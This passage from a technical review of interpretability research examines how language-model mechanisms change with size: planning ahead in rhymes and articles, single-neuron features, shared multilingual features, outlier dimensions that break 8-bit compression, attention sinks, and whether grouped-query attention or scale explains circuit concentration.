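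Backward planning requires the rest of the line to suit the new rhyme too. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and altered second lines, then had the model complete each one while still steering it toward the new rhyme. If the altered line suited that rhyme better, the model should have produced the rhyme more often after it than after the original. The model produced the rhyme about equally often after both.

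The intervention changed the words in the middle of the line, and in the 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models it changed them more than random sampling did. Without steering, the altered lines led back to the original rhyme about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original lines. The figure for the original lines is inflated because the test used only couplets that had originally rhymed. The two largest models show slight signs of backward planning, but Hanna and Ameisen rightly describe the evidence as weak.

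### Planning a short phrase

Some couplets in the 14-billion-parameter model involved a feature for one particular word rather than for a rhyme. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night", which could be a plan for a short phrase. Hanna and Ameisen collected similar features from the couplet circuits and activated them while the models continued sentences from simple children's stories.

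With the "night" feature active, a sentence about a girl who saw a cat and followed it became "She saw a cat in the night". A "dream" feature often led to "recurring dream" or "American dream". In both cases, the model also wrote preceding words that fit the new word, as backward planning requires. Larger models produced the chosen word more often, and they also adapted the words before it more often.

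But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, made sense up to that point and adapted the text to it. The result also depended on how strongly the researchers activated the feature, and such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. A phrase like "in the night" is so common that the model may have stored it as a sequence, so the objection about single units also applies to these cases.

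### Evidence from other model families

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 2B. Gemma completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but they found no evidence of planning. Suppressing the "habit" features didn't change the words before the rhyme, whereas a similar intervention in Haiku did. The same Gemma model's circuit for the capital of Texas resembles Haiku's, so a small model may share one mechanism with Haiku and lack another. However, researchers used different tools on the two models, and they may have failed to detect a feature that Gemma has.

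By contrast, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, report planning in all 23 open models they tested, though it was weaker in small models. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Maar, Paperno and colleagues used steering vectors instead of transcoders. To steer from "-ing" rhymes to "-ight" rhymes, for example, they subtracted the average activation on lines ending in "-ing" from the average on lines ending in "-ight", multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result to the residual stream at one token.

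Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. This alone is weak evidence of planning, because steering there has much the same effect as replacing the word. A model that improvises, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the rhyming position, would still base its choice on the altered version of that word.

The better evidence comes from what Maar and colleagues call regeneration. They took the second line a model had written, removed its last word, and had the model complete it without seeing the first line. Consider their example from Gemma-2 9B, in which the first line ends in "a bird's wing":

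| Condition | Second line |
|---|---|
| No steering | "Soaring above where true joy will sing" |
| Steered toward "-ight" | "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" |

After "bathed in a golden", "light" is a likely word even to a reader who doesn't know about the rhyme. In all 23 models, unsteered lines led to their own rhyme more often than chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme nearly as often. The subject of the first line can't easily explain the steered result, because that line still ended in the old rhyme.

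This conflicts with the weak backward planning that Hanna and Ameisen found, but their test was less sensitive. The first line was still in the model's context when it completed the second, so the original rhyme remained available even if the altered line led up to a different one. Their search also missed many rhyme features, whereas a steering vector changes everything that differs on average between two sets of lines. Running the regeneration test on Hanna and Ameisen's altered couplets would show whether the difference in method explains the disagreement.

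Maar and colleagues also steered models between pairs of answers such as "an eye" and "a heart". The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models, including small ones. Their prompts contained an example of each article, which may have made "an" easier for small models to choose than in Hanna and Ameisen's prompts, which had only one completed example. The steering vector could also have encoded the article itself, because Maar and colleagues, unlike Hanna and Ameisen, didn't freeze the later features.

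A further experiment, on Gemma-3 27B, was meant to separate the planned answer from the verb. The model answered questions such as how many keys are left after 4 of 7 are lost. Steering from "3" toward "1" produced "is" 9.4% of the time and "1" 9.0% of the time, averaged over ten test questions. Nearly all of the effect on the verb came from the question about keys, where the rates were 93% and 58%. Simply adding "is" to the prompt never produced "1", which suggests that steering had also changed the planned number. But steering from "1" toward "3" changed the verb in about half the cases and never the number, so the vector can affect agreement without affecting the answer.

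### Where a model keeps the rhyme

Haiku's plan for the rhyme was at the newline. Maar and colleagues could steer rhymes strongly at that position only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word in 14 models from three families. They compared the accuracy of probes on the newline with that of probes on the first token of the second line, and the newline's advantage grew with model size. In Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion, and in the other two families it was clear only in the largest models.

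Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models rely on this information. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activations at one position from one run into the other. The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the first line of the run they copied from when they replaced the activations at every layer at that position.

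| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relies on the newline, even though probes can read the rhyme there in the largest model of each family. This supports Hanna and Ameisen's objection to probes. Using probes alone, researchers would have concluded that all three families develop a plan at the newline as model size increases.

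In Gemma-3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, but patching all five changed the rhyme 57% of the time, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the entire residual stream at the newline in the best layer. The result comes from only five pairs of lines, and the success rate varied a lot between them.

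Size doesn't explain why Gemma-3 27B uses the newline. Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B are larger but don't use it. Gemma-2 9B does, but the larger Gemma-3 12B doesn't. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is architecture or training.

A model can plan a rhyme without relying on the newline, by leaving the rhyme at the last word and attending to it throughout the next line. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the newline or the last word in Gemma-3 27B, the model could still rhyme and prepare for the rhyme, though its regeneration score was highest with both positions available. Only blocking both did serious damage. The lack of a newline mechanism in other models therefore shows that they store the rhyme differently, but doesn't rule out backward planning.

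### Preparing for later tokens in ordinary text

Couplets and agreement tasks make planning easy to test, but they reveal little about how often models plan in ordinary text. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked more broadly why information computed at one token might help with later ones. The model may compute it because it will help later, which they call pre-caching. Alternatively, information that helps with the current prediction may also turn out to be useful later, which they call the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

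To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained models myopically, so that training didn't reward the computation at one token for helping with later ones. If ordinary models depend on pre-caching, myopic ones should do much worse. They found little evidence of pre-caching at the size of GPT-2, but it became more important in larger models, which agrees with the general trend in Qwen-3.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) gives evidence against pre-caching as the reason later tokens can be predicted from a model's activations. It describes a linear predictor that used Gemma 2's activations to guess tokens up to five places beyond the next one. The features that looked most like products of pre-caching contributed less to these guesses than features that served the immediate prediction. This result favors the breadcrumbs explanation of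 why probes can read future tokens. It doesn't rule out causal planning on particular tasks, because the predictor shows only what can be read from the activations, not whether the model uses it.

Pre-caching and latent planning also overlap only partly. The "accountant" features help predict the next token because they determine the article, so training can reinforce them immediately, without pre-caching. A rhyme prepared at the start of a line is less immediately useful, which might help explain why Qwen-3 models plan better when choosing an article than when writing a couplet.

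How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task it is trained on. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on artificial grammars with models trained to find paths. In the grammar models, the computation before the first output was related mainly to the next few tokens. In the path-finding models, it contained a lot of information about much later tokens. These results are correlational, but they make it unlikely that size alone determines how far ahead a model plans.

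### A threshold or gradual growth

Qwen-3 models first choose "an" reliably at 14 billion parameters. This doesn't show a sudden change in ability, because the 80% mark for reliability is arbitrary and the models in between improve steadily. The measure also hides early progress, since it counts a success only when "an" is the model's top prediction. Suppose the probability of "an" after some prompt rises from 10% to 30% to 45% to 60% over four sizes, and "a" gets the rest. The first three models all fail on that prompt, even though the third is much closer to succeeding than the first.

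The planning features also suggest that the mechanism develops gradually with model size. When "an" is correct, the two smallest models seldom have many of these features active. The 4-billion and 8-billion models have many active when they succeed but far fewer when they fail. The 14-billion model has many active either way. Hanna and Ameisen call the mechanism in the 4-billion and 8-billion models nascent, and its main weakness seems to be that the planning features activate too rarely.

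Planning also appears at different sizes for different tasks. Models reach perfect performance on the is/are task at 8 billion parameters and become reliable on a/an at 14 billion, while backward planning in couplets is weak at every size studied. Forward planning generally improves before backward planning. Planning for one exact word may appear at larger sizes than planning for any word with the right sound. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer a line toward "night" or "light" specifically, they could change the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3 27B.

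The clearest jump is in Gemma-3's newline mechanism, which is absent at 12 billion parameters and strong at 27 billion. Because there is no model between these two sizes, even this change could be gradual. Overall, the evidence favors several planning abilities that strengthen at different sizes over a single ability that appears all at once.

### Why planning might develop late

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard for a model to learn. The model has to represent the later word and learn how that word constrains the text before it, which differs for articles, verbs and rhymes. It may therefore learn simpler ways to improve its predictions first. It would learn common tasks earlier, such as choosing an article, because learning them reduces the training loss more. Rarer tasks, such as writing couplets, would require a larger model with room for both.

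The usual training method may also do little to encourage planning. During pretraining, a model predicts each token of an existing text, then receives the correct token before predicting the next one. If it fails to predict "an" before "accountant", it still receives "an", so the mistake doesn't affect the next prediction. But when a model writes its own text, a wrong article stays in the text. Hanna and Ameisen therefore expect reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs to encourage planning more than pretraining does, though they didn't test this.

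Comparisons between base models and their instruction-tuned versions show that training affects planning at a fixed size, but they don't identify which part of training is responsible. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning after instruction tuning on most of their rhyme measures. The instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models were much better at choosing "is", while the base models were slightly better at choosing "an". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, since instruction tuning includes a lot of arithmetic and the task of choosing "an" is closer to ordinary text.

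## Neurons and feature dimensions that appear as models grow

Planning features are units of a transcoder, which researchers train separately for each model. Researchers can also compare units that belong to the models themselves, such as MLP neurons or the individual numbers in the residual stream. The best-known size threshold for anything inside a language model, at about 6.7 billion parameters, concerns the numbers in the residual stream.

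### Probes limited to a few neurons

An ordinary probe can combine every neuron in a layer, so its success doesn't show whether a model represents a concept with one neuron or with thousands. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited each probe to *k* neurons and varied *k* from 256 down to 1. For example, they trained a probe to recognize French text, kept the neurons with the largest coefficients and retrained the probe on those, repeating until only one neuron was left. If that neuron alone identifies French in new texts, it is a candidate for a "French neuron".

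"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" probed seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features. In early layers, the models spread many features over several neurons. For example, three neurons in one layer responded to "social security" but also to many unrelated phrases. Only the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from other word pairs. In middle layers, some neurons seemed to respond to a single kind of context. One neuron in Pythia 1B was active on the word "return" only in Go programs.

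On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature, but this wasn't true of every kind of feature.

| Change as models grow | Features |
|---|---|
| One neuron becomes a better indicator | programming languages, facts about people |
| Little change | parts of speech, compound words |
| One neuron becomes a worse indicator | some simple properties of the written text |

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models may learn the most useful things first, as Hanna and Ameisen suggest for planning (covered in a later section). Even the smallest models would then represent parts of speech, while only larger ones would represent rarer facts. The opposite trend, they suggest, could occur because larger models split a feature among several neurons. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants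 in Python code and words capitalized for emphasis online. The larger model would then represent capitalized words in more detail, but no single neuron would identify all of them.

The capital-letter example is only an illustration of a split. To demonstrate one, researchers could try to predict a coarse neuron's activity from that of a few finer neurons. Gurnee and colleagues propose this test but didn't run it.

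Part of the first trend may come from larger models having more neurons to search. Pythia-6.9B has about 524,000 MLP neurons, compared with 12,000 in the 70-million-parameter model. A high score also doesn't prove that a neuron responds to only one feature. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score.

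A large model can have a clean French neuron and depend on it very little. Ablating one such neuron (setting it to zero) raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons, as would happen if the number of neurons handling French grew in proportion to the total. With only two models, that match could be a coincidence, and other neurons may have compensated for the missing one.

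### Features shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues looked for features that respond to the same meaning in different languages. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the circuit, 20 were active on all three prompts. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language the question was asked.

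To estimate how common such sharing is, they took paragraphs on many topics, translated them, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of texts, they calculated

overlap = features active in both texts / features active in at least one of them

If an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 100 features and share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

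Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers overlapped much more. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the other two languages, which use a different script. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

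Two models are too few to establish a trend. The overlap could also differ simply because one model's transcoder divides concepts more finely than the other's, even if both models represent languages in the same way.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compares models retrained with different proportions of English and reports that the mix of languages in the training data also shapes their shared representations. But shared features formed even without English or any other dominant language, so they don't seem to depend on the model translating everything into one main language.

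### Outlier dimensions and 8-bit compression

In the vector that an attention layer or MLP takes as input, most numbers usually stay between about −3.5 and 3.5. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found that a few dimensions of the vector hold much larger values, up to 20 times as large as in the others. (They call every dimension a "feature", whether or not it stands for a recognizable concept.)

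A dimension counted as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and 6% of the positions. A Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters produced about 150,000 outlier values on a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six dimensions.

The models rely heavily on these dimensions. Setting at most seven of them to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while doing the same to seven random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.)

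Dettmers and colleagues discovered the outliers while trying to compress models by storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 or 32. A common method scales a group of numbers so that the largest becomes 127, then rounds them all to whole numbers:

x₈ = round(127 · x / largest magnitude in the group)

If the largest magnitude in the group is 3.5, a value of 0.2 becomes 7, which converts back to 0.19. If the group also contains an outlier of 60, 0.2 becomes 0. To avoid this, Dettmers and colleagues kept the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and compressed everything else. The table gives the perplexity of Meta's models with both methods.

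| Parameters | Uncompressed | All values in 8 bits | Outlier dimensions kept in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 25.65 | 35.84 | 25.83 |
| 1.3B | 15.91 | 16.82 | 15.93 |
| 2.7B | 14.43 | 14.98 | 14.44 |
| 6.7B | 13.30 | 14.13 | 13.24 |
| 13B | 12.45 | 16.48 | 12.45 |

Full 8-bit compression makes the 13-billion-parameter model worse than the uncompressed 1.3-billion-parameter one. Keeping the outlier dimensions in 16 bits prevents the damage, which is good evidence that these dimensions cause it.

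However, the threshold is less clear in these figures than its reputation suggests. The 6.7-billion-parameter model loses 0.83, slightly less than the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the smallest model loses the most. The failure at 6.7 billion parameters is clearer in the accuracy on four benchmarks of OPT, the other Meta model family in the study.

### Sudden against size, smooth against perplexity

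The next table lists, in order of size, the ten models in which Dettmers and colleagues counted outliers. The typical value is the median magnitude of the most common outlier.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Positions affected | Typical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | 7 |
| Meta | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | 23 |
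| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | 6 |
| Meta | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | 9 |
| Meta | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | 17 |
| Meta | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 |
| Meta | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 |

Between 6.0 and 6.7 billion parameters, the outliers spread from 62% of the layers to all of them. But the smaller model, GPT-J, comes from EleutherAI, while the larger one comes from Meta. Among Meta's models alone, the change could have happened anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters.

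When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the same data against perplexity, they saw a smooth, accelerating curve instead. The two plots look different because they space the models differently. GPT-J has more than twice as many parameters as Meta's 2.7-billion model, but its perplexity is only 0.6 lower. Meta's 6.7-billion model has just 12% more parameters than GPT-J, but its perplexity is 0.5 lower. GPT-J and the 6.7-billion model are therefore almost on top of each other in a plot against size, so any difference between them looks like a jump. In a plot against perplexity, the three models are about evenly spaced, and the same difference looks like the steep end of a curve.

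Perplexity also reflects differences in training between models of similar size. The largest GPT-2 model is slightly bigger than Meta's 1.3-billion-parameter model but has half as many outlier dimensions and a much worse perplexity. Across the models, the number of outlier dimensions never drops as perplexity falls. Dettmers and colleagues conclude that the change depends more on perplexity than on size, and that size is only one of many factors, along with the amount and quality of training data.

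The smooth curve fits the number of dimensions better than it fits the share of layers. For the five models with the lowest perplexity, that share goes from 64% to 52%, then 62%, 100% and 100%. The cutoff at 6 can also make gradual growth look sudden. A dimension whose values grew from 5 to 7 throughout the network would go from being counted as affecting no layers to affecting all of them. The cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because the typical value in Meta's models also rose from 16 to 40 between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, though it was already 23 in the smallest of those models.

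### Large models without harmful outliers, small models with them

OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B are almost the same size, but 8-bit compression harms OPT much more. Because the two models differ in many ways, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues trained models of one design from scratch and changed only the training settings (*Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, 2023).

At 6 billion parameters, stronger weight decay, which pulls a model's weights toward zero during training, reduced the performance lost to compression from 1.36% to 0.09%. Capping the size of training updates also reduced this loss in performance, while dropout increased it. Training in fp16, the number format used for OPT, made models more sensitive to compression than training in bf16, the format used for BLOOM. All these models performed similarly before compression, except the one with the most dropout. With the best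 settings, a model with 52 billion parameters lost only about 0.25% of its performance when compressed.

The differences at 6 billion parameters are much smaller than the collapse of the largest compressed OPT models, so these settings may not explain all of that collapse. But the 52-billion-parameter model shows that models can grow past 6.7 billion parameters without developing harmful outliers. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that outliers depend on training conditions and aren't inherent to scale, although *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) cites their work for the claim that outliers become more pronounced as models scale.

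Small models can have harmful outliers too. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, trained transformers with about 130 million parameters and measured how unequal their dimensions were. This measure needs no cutoff:

K = mean of s_j⁴ / (mean of s_j²)²

Here s_j is the typical magnitude (root mean square) of dimension *j*. K is 1 if all dimensions are equally large, and equals the number of dimensions if a single one dominates completely. In standard transformers, K rose sharply during training, whichever type of normalization they used. It stayed much lower in transformers that had no normalization layers and used other safeguards to keep training stable.

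At 1.2 billion parameters, the standard and the modified transformer both reached a perplexity of 13.9, even though the modified one had far weaker outliers. This suggests that perplexity does not determine whether outliers appear. The link that Dettmers and colleagues saw could hold only for models built and trained in the usual way.

The optimizer, the procedure that updates a model's weights during training, also matters. The usual choice, Adam, sets a separate step size for each weight. He and colleagues compared Adam with SOAP, an optimizer that doesn't treat each weight separately, in models the size of the smallest OPT model.

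| 125-million-parameter model | Perplexity before compression | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer with Adam | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Modified transformer with SOAP | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Compression therefore fails badly in a standard model more than 50 times smaller than the supposed threshold, but changing the model's design and optimizer together nearly eliminates the problem. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a longer training run by Park and colleagues (2025), who replaced the Adam optimizer and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The usual outliers did not appear.

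Researchers had seen outliers in small models before the 2022 study. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links those in BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, to how often tokens occur in the training text. It also describes an earlier experiment with a small BERT model, in which outliers appeared by step 50,000 of 250,000, at about the time the model's predictions began to improve. The warm-up phase of training ended at the same time, so the experiment can't show that the outliers caused the improvement or the reverse.

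### What extreme values do in attention

Outliers probably persist because attention heads use them. The softmax function makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on the first token or on a punctuation mark, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink controls the size of the head's output. If 95% of the weight goes to a token from which the head copies almost nothing, the output shrinks to about 5% of what it would otherwise be.

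*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces this process in Llama 2 7B. Unusually large weights in the second layer's MLP produce values in two dimensions that are up to a thousand times the average, mainly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning. In the next layer, these values make the keys of those tokens match the queries of other tokens, so the heads attend to the tokens with extreme values. More than 95% of these tokens also received unusually high attention. The final layers cancel the extreme values with opposite ones. The paper reports that changing the attention design to eliminate the outliers made models train faster and compress better.

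Other papers give different explanations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the sudden appearance of extreme values to the normalization and weights of one layer. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that attributes first-token attention to softmax, but the outliers partly to optimizers like Adam. These explanations are compatible if softmax leads heads to use a sink and the optimizer and normalization affect how the model forms one.

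Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, divide outliers into massive activations, which occur at a few tokens, and those that affect one dimension at most positions. The outliers that Dettmers and colleagues found in the 6.7-billion-parameter model affect 75% of positions, so they are mainly of the second kind. The sinks in Llama 2 7B involve massive activations.

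Larger models don't necessarily have larger massive activations. The largest early value was about 328 in Llama 3.2 3B, 301 in Llama 3.1 8B, 1,211 in Llama 2 13B and 9,057 in Qwen2.5 7B. Models also depend on these activations to different degrees. When Raman and colleagues replaced them in the MLP output with averages, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.4 to over a million in Llama 2 13B, but only from 14.80 to 14.84 in a GPT-2 model.

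Removing the same values one step earlier, before the MLP's last matrix, did almost no harm, even in Llama. This is hard to reconcile with the first result, because the earlier removal should also have kept the extreme values out of the output.

### Reading a size threshold

The findings on outlier dimensions suggest some checks for other apparent thresholds. The models just below and just above the threshold should belong to the same family, and the measure should be continuous, like K or the typical value of an outlier. Plotting the measure against perplexity as well as size helps reveal differences in training, though a smooth curve doesn't prove that perplexity causes the change. A later section covers similar questions in the dispute over whether sudden gains in benchmark scores are real.

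The most direct way to test whether a mechanism's appearance depends on size alone is to keep the size fixed and change the training or design. If the mechanism then appears in a smaller model or disappears from a larger one, the threshold depends on how the models are trained or designed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which drew attention to abilities that appear only above some size, suggests treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables and notes that better data could lower a threshold.

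Li and Webb ran a test of this kind when they found symbol abstraction heads in a network the size of GPT-2 small. The studies of Chinchilla's correct letter heads and Gemma-3's newline mechanism each compared models within one family, which avoids the problem with GPT-J. But neither study included such a test, so further work could still change both thresholds.

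## Whether attention design or size explains differences between circuits

Models of different sizes often differ in design too. One common difference is whether attention heads share keys and values. In GPT-2 and Pythia, which use multi-head attention, each head computes its own. In many newer models, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, several heads share them, a design called grouped-query attention. If sharing changes how a model arranges its circuits, researchers comparing an older small model with a newer large one could mistake an effect of design for an effect of size.

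### How heads share keys and values

With grouped-query attention, each head still has its own queries, so heads in the same group can attend to different tokens. But they all match against the same keys and copy from the same values. If a layer has *h* query heads and *n* sets of keys and values, each set serves r = h/n heads. Numbering from zero, head *i* computes

softmax(Q_i · K_gᵀ / √d) · V_g, where g is i/r rounded down

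and *d* is the length of a query vector. In multi-head attention, r is 1. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 sets per layer, so each set serves 7 heads.

Heads share keys and values to save memory. While writing text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and grouping makes this store *r* times smaller. But sharing could also create a bottleneck, because all seven heads have to copy from the same value vector for each token. If a researcher sets that vector to zero, all seven lose their output.

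### Pythia against Qwen2.5

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Sohan Venkatesh argues that attention design predicts a circuit's concentration better than parameter count does. He compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on indirect object identification, induction (copying from random repeated sequences), and recall of facts such as the capital of France. He removed attention heads in order of importance and counted how many he had to remove to destroy 80% of the model's performance.

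| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts known to all three models of the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Qwen2.5 models need fewer removals than Pythia models on every task, even when the Qwen2.5 model is much larger. Within Pythia, the number of removals shows no steady trend with size, although Tigges and colleagues found more components in the circuits of larger Pythia models.

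The table's entry for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B is uncertain, because Venkatesh's own table gives one removal but his text gives eight. The Pythia figures depend heavily on the choice of facts. When he tested Pythia-6.9B on all the facts it could recall, instead of only those that the smaller Pythia models could recall too, the number of removals fell from 93 to 4. So a model with multi-head attention can also look concentrated. Self-repair could also raise the counts.

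### What one removal takes out

The counts for Pythia and Qwen2.5 aren't directly comparable, because one removal silences a single head in Pythia but a whole group of six or seven in Qwen2.5. For example, the five most important heads for identifying the indirect object in Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0. All five use the same keys and values, so the same removal was probably measured five times.

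The next table converts the induction counts into query heads, assuming that each removal in Qwen2.5 silenced a different group. The true numbers would be lower if some removals fell in the same group.

| Model | Removals | Query heads silenced, at most | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 22 | 6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 28 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 14 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 36 | 11% |
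| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 42 | 5% |

Counted this way, Qwen2.5's induction circuits are not necessarily more concentrated than Pythia's. The order reverses on the indirect-object task, where Qwen2.5's circuits have six or seven heads and Pythia's have two to five. Only the difference in factual recall is too large for the conversion to explain.

The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges. He gave the Pythia models sentences to complete and the Qwen2.5 models questions to answer. The set of facts that all three models in a family knew also differed, with 84 facts for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5.

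Another weakness of the indirect-object results is that the Pythia models preferred the right name by only 0.29 to 0.55 logits before Venkatesh removed any heads, compared with the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small. From such a low baseline, a small drop can count as 80% damage. Venkatesh also scored each head on just 20 sentences.

*Architecture, Not Scale* is a preprint by one author. It is in the program of ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, but nobody appears to have repeated its experiments yet.

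### The move to layer 0

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the most important attention head for indirect objects is in the last layer, and the one for facts is in layer 4. In the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, both are in layer 0, the first layer. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, but the change could also be gradual, since there is only one model below it and none between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

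He reports that removing all attention heads in layer 0 cut accuracy on facts by 36% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 97% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. He gives the same figures for removing only the top group, so it isn't clear which removal produced them. In Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, removing all attention heads in any one layer cut accuracy on the shared facts by at most 30%. If the Qwen2.5 figures are for whole layers, this comparison avoids the counting problem and is better evidence of a real difference between the families.

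But grouped-query attention can't be the whole reason for the move to layer 0. The 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter models have nearly the same attention design, with two sets of keys and values per layer, each serving seven heads in the smaller model and six in the larger. Yet only the larger model depends on layer 0 for facts. This difference between sizes within one family is hard to reconcile with the claim that architecture matters and scale doesn't.

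The heads in layer 0 may not belong to a circuit for facts or names. Every later layer builds on layer 0's output, so removing its attention could disable the model generally. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random middle-layer head on the indirect-object task, which did no harm. He also removed heads from other layers on factual recall in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and accuracy improved, which is slightly surprising.

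These controls show that not every removal is harmful, but they can't show that the damage from layer 0 is specific to the task, because middle layers are robust to removal in general. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that dropping the first layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models was catastrophic, while dropping a middle layer did far less harm. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial for predicting text. Both studies removed the layer's MLP along with its attention, so they don't show how important the attention is by itself.

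A better control would be to remove the same group and measure the loss on ordinary text or an unrelated task. Venkatesh doesn't report one, and his other results point both ways. In both larger Qwen2.5 models, the top heads for facts and for indirect objects belong to the same group. These tasks are so different that a step essential to both is probably useful for many others. But without this group, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored the wrong name 1.03 logits higher than the right one. A model that could no longer process the sentence should score the two names about equally, so some of its ability to handle names must have survived.

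Setting a head's values to zero can also damage the model even if the head carries no information about the task. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) points out that a head may add nearly the same vector whatever the input, and zeroing removes this constant. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a likely case in one attention layer. Removing one constant-like part of the layer's output destroyed performance, probably because that part sets the usual size of the activations. Removing the other traced parts lowered the probability of the right token only from 0.547 to 0.498. Replacing the layer-0 values in Qwen2.5 with their averages would keep such a constant.

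### Other models with shared keys and values

If grouped-query attention concentrates circuits, it should do so in other model families too. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied how six models answer questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" All six use grouped-query attention, and each answered at least 98% of the questions correctly.

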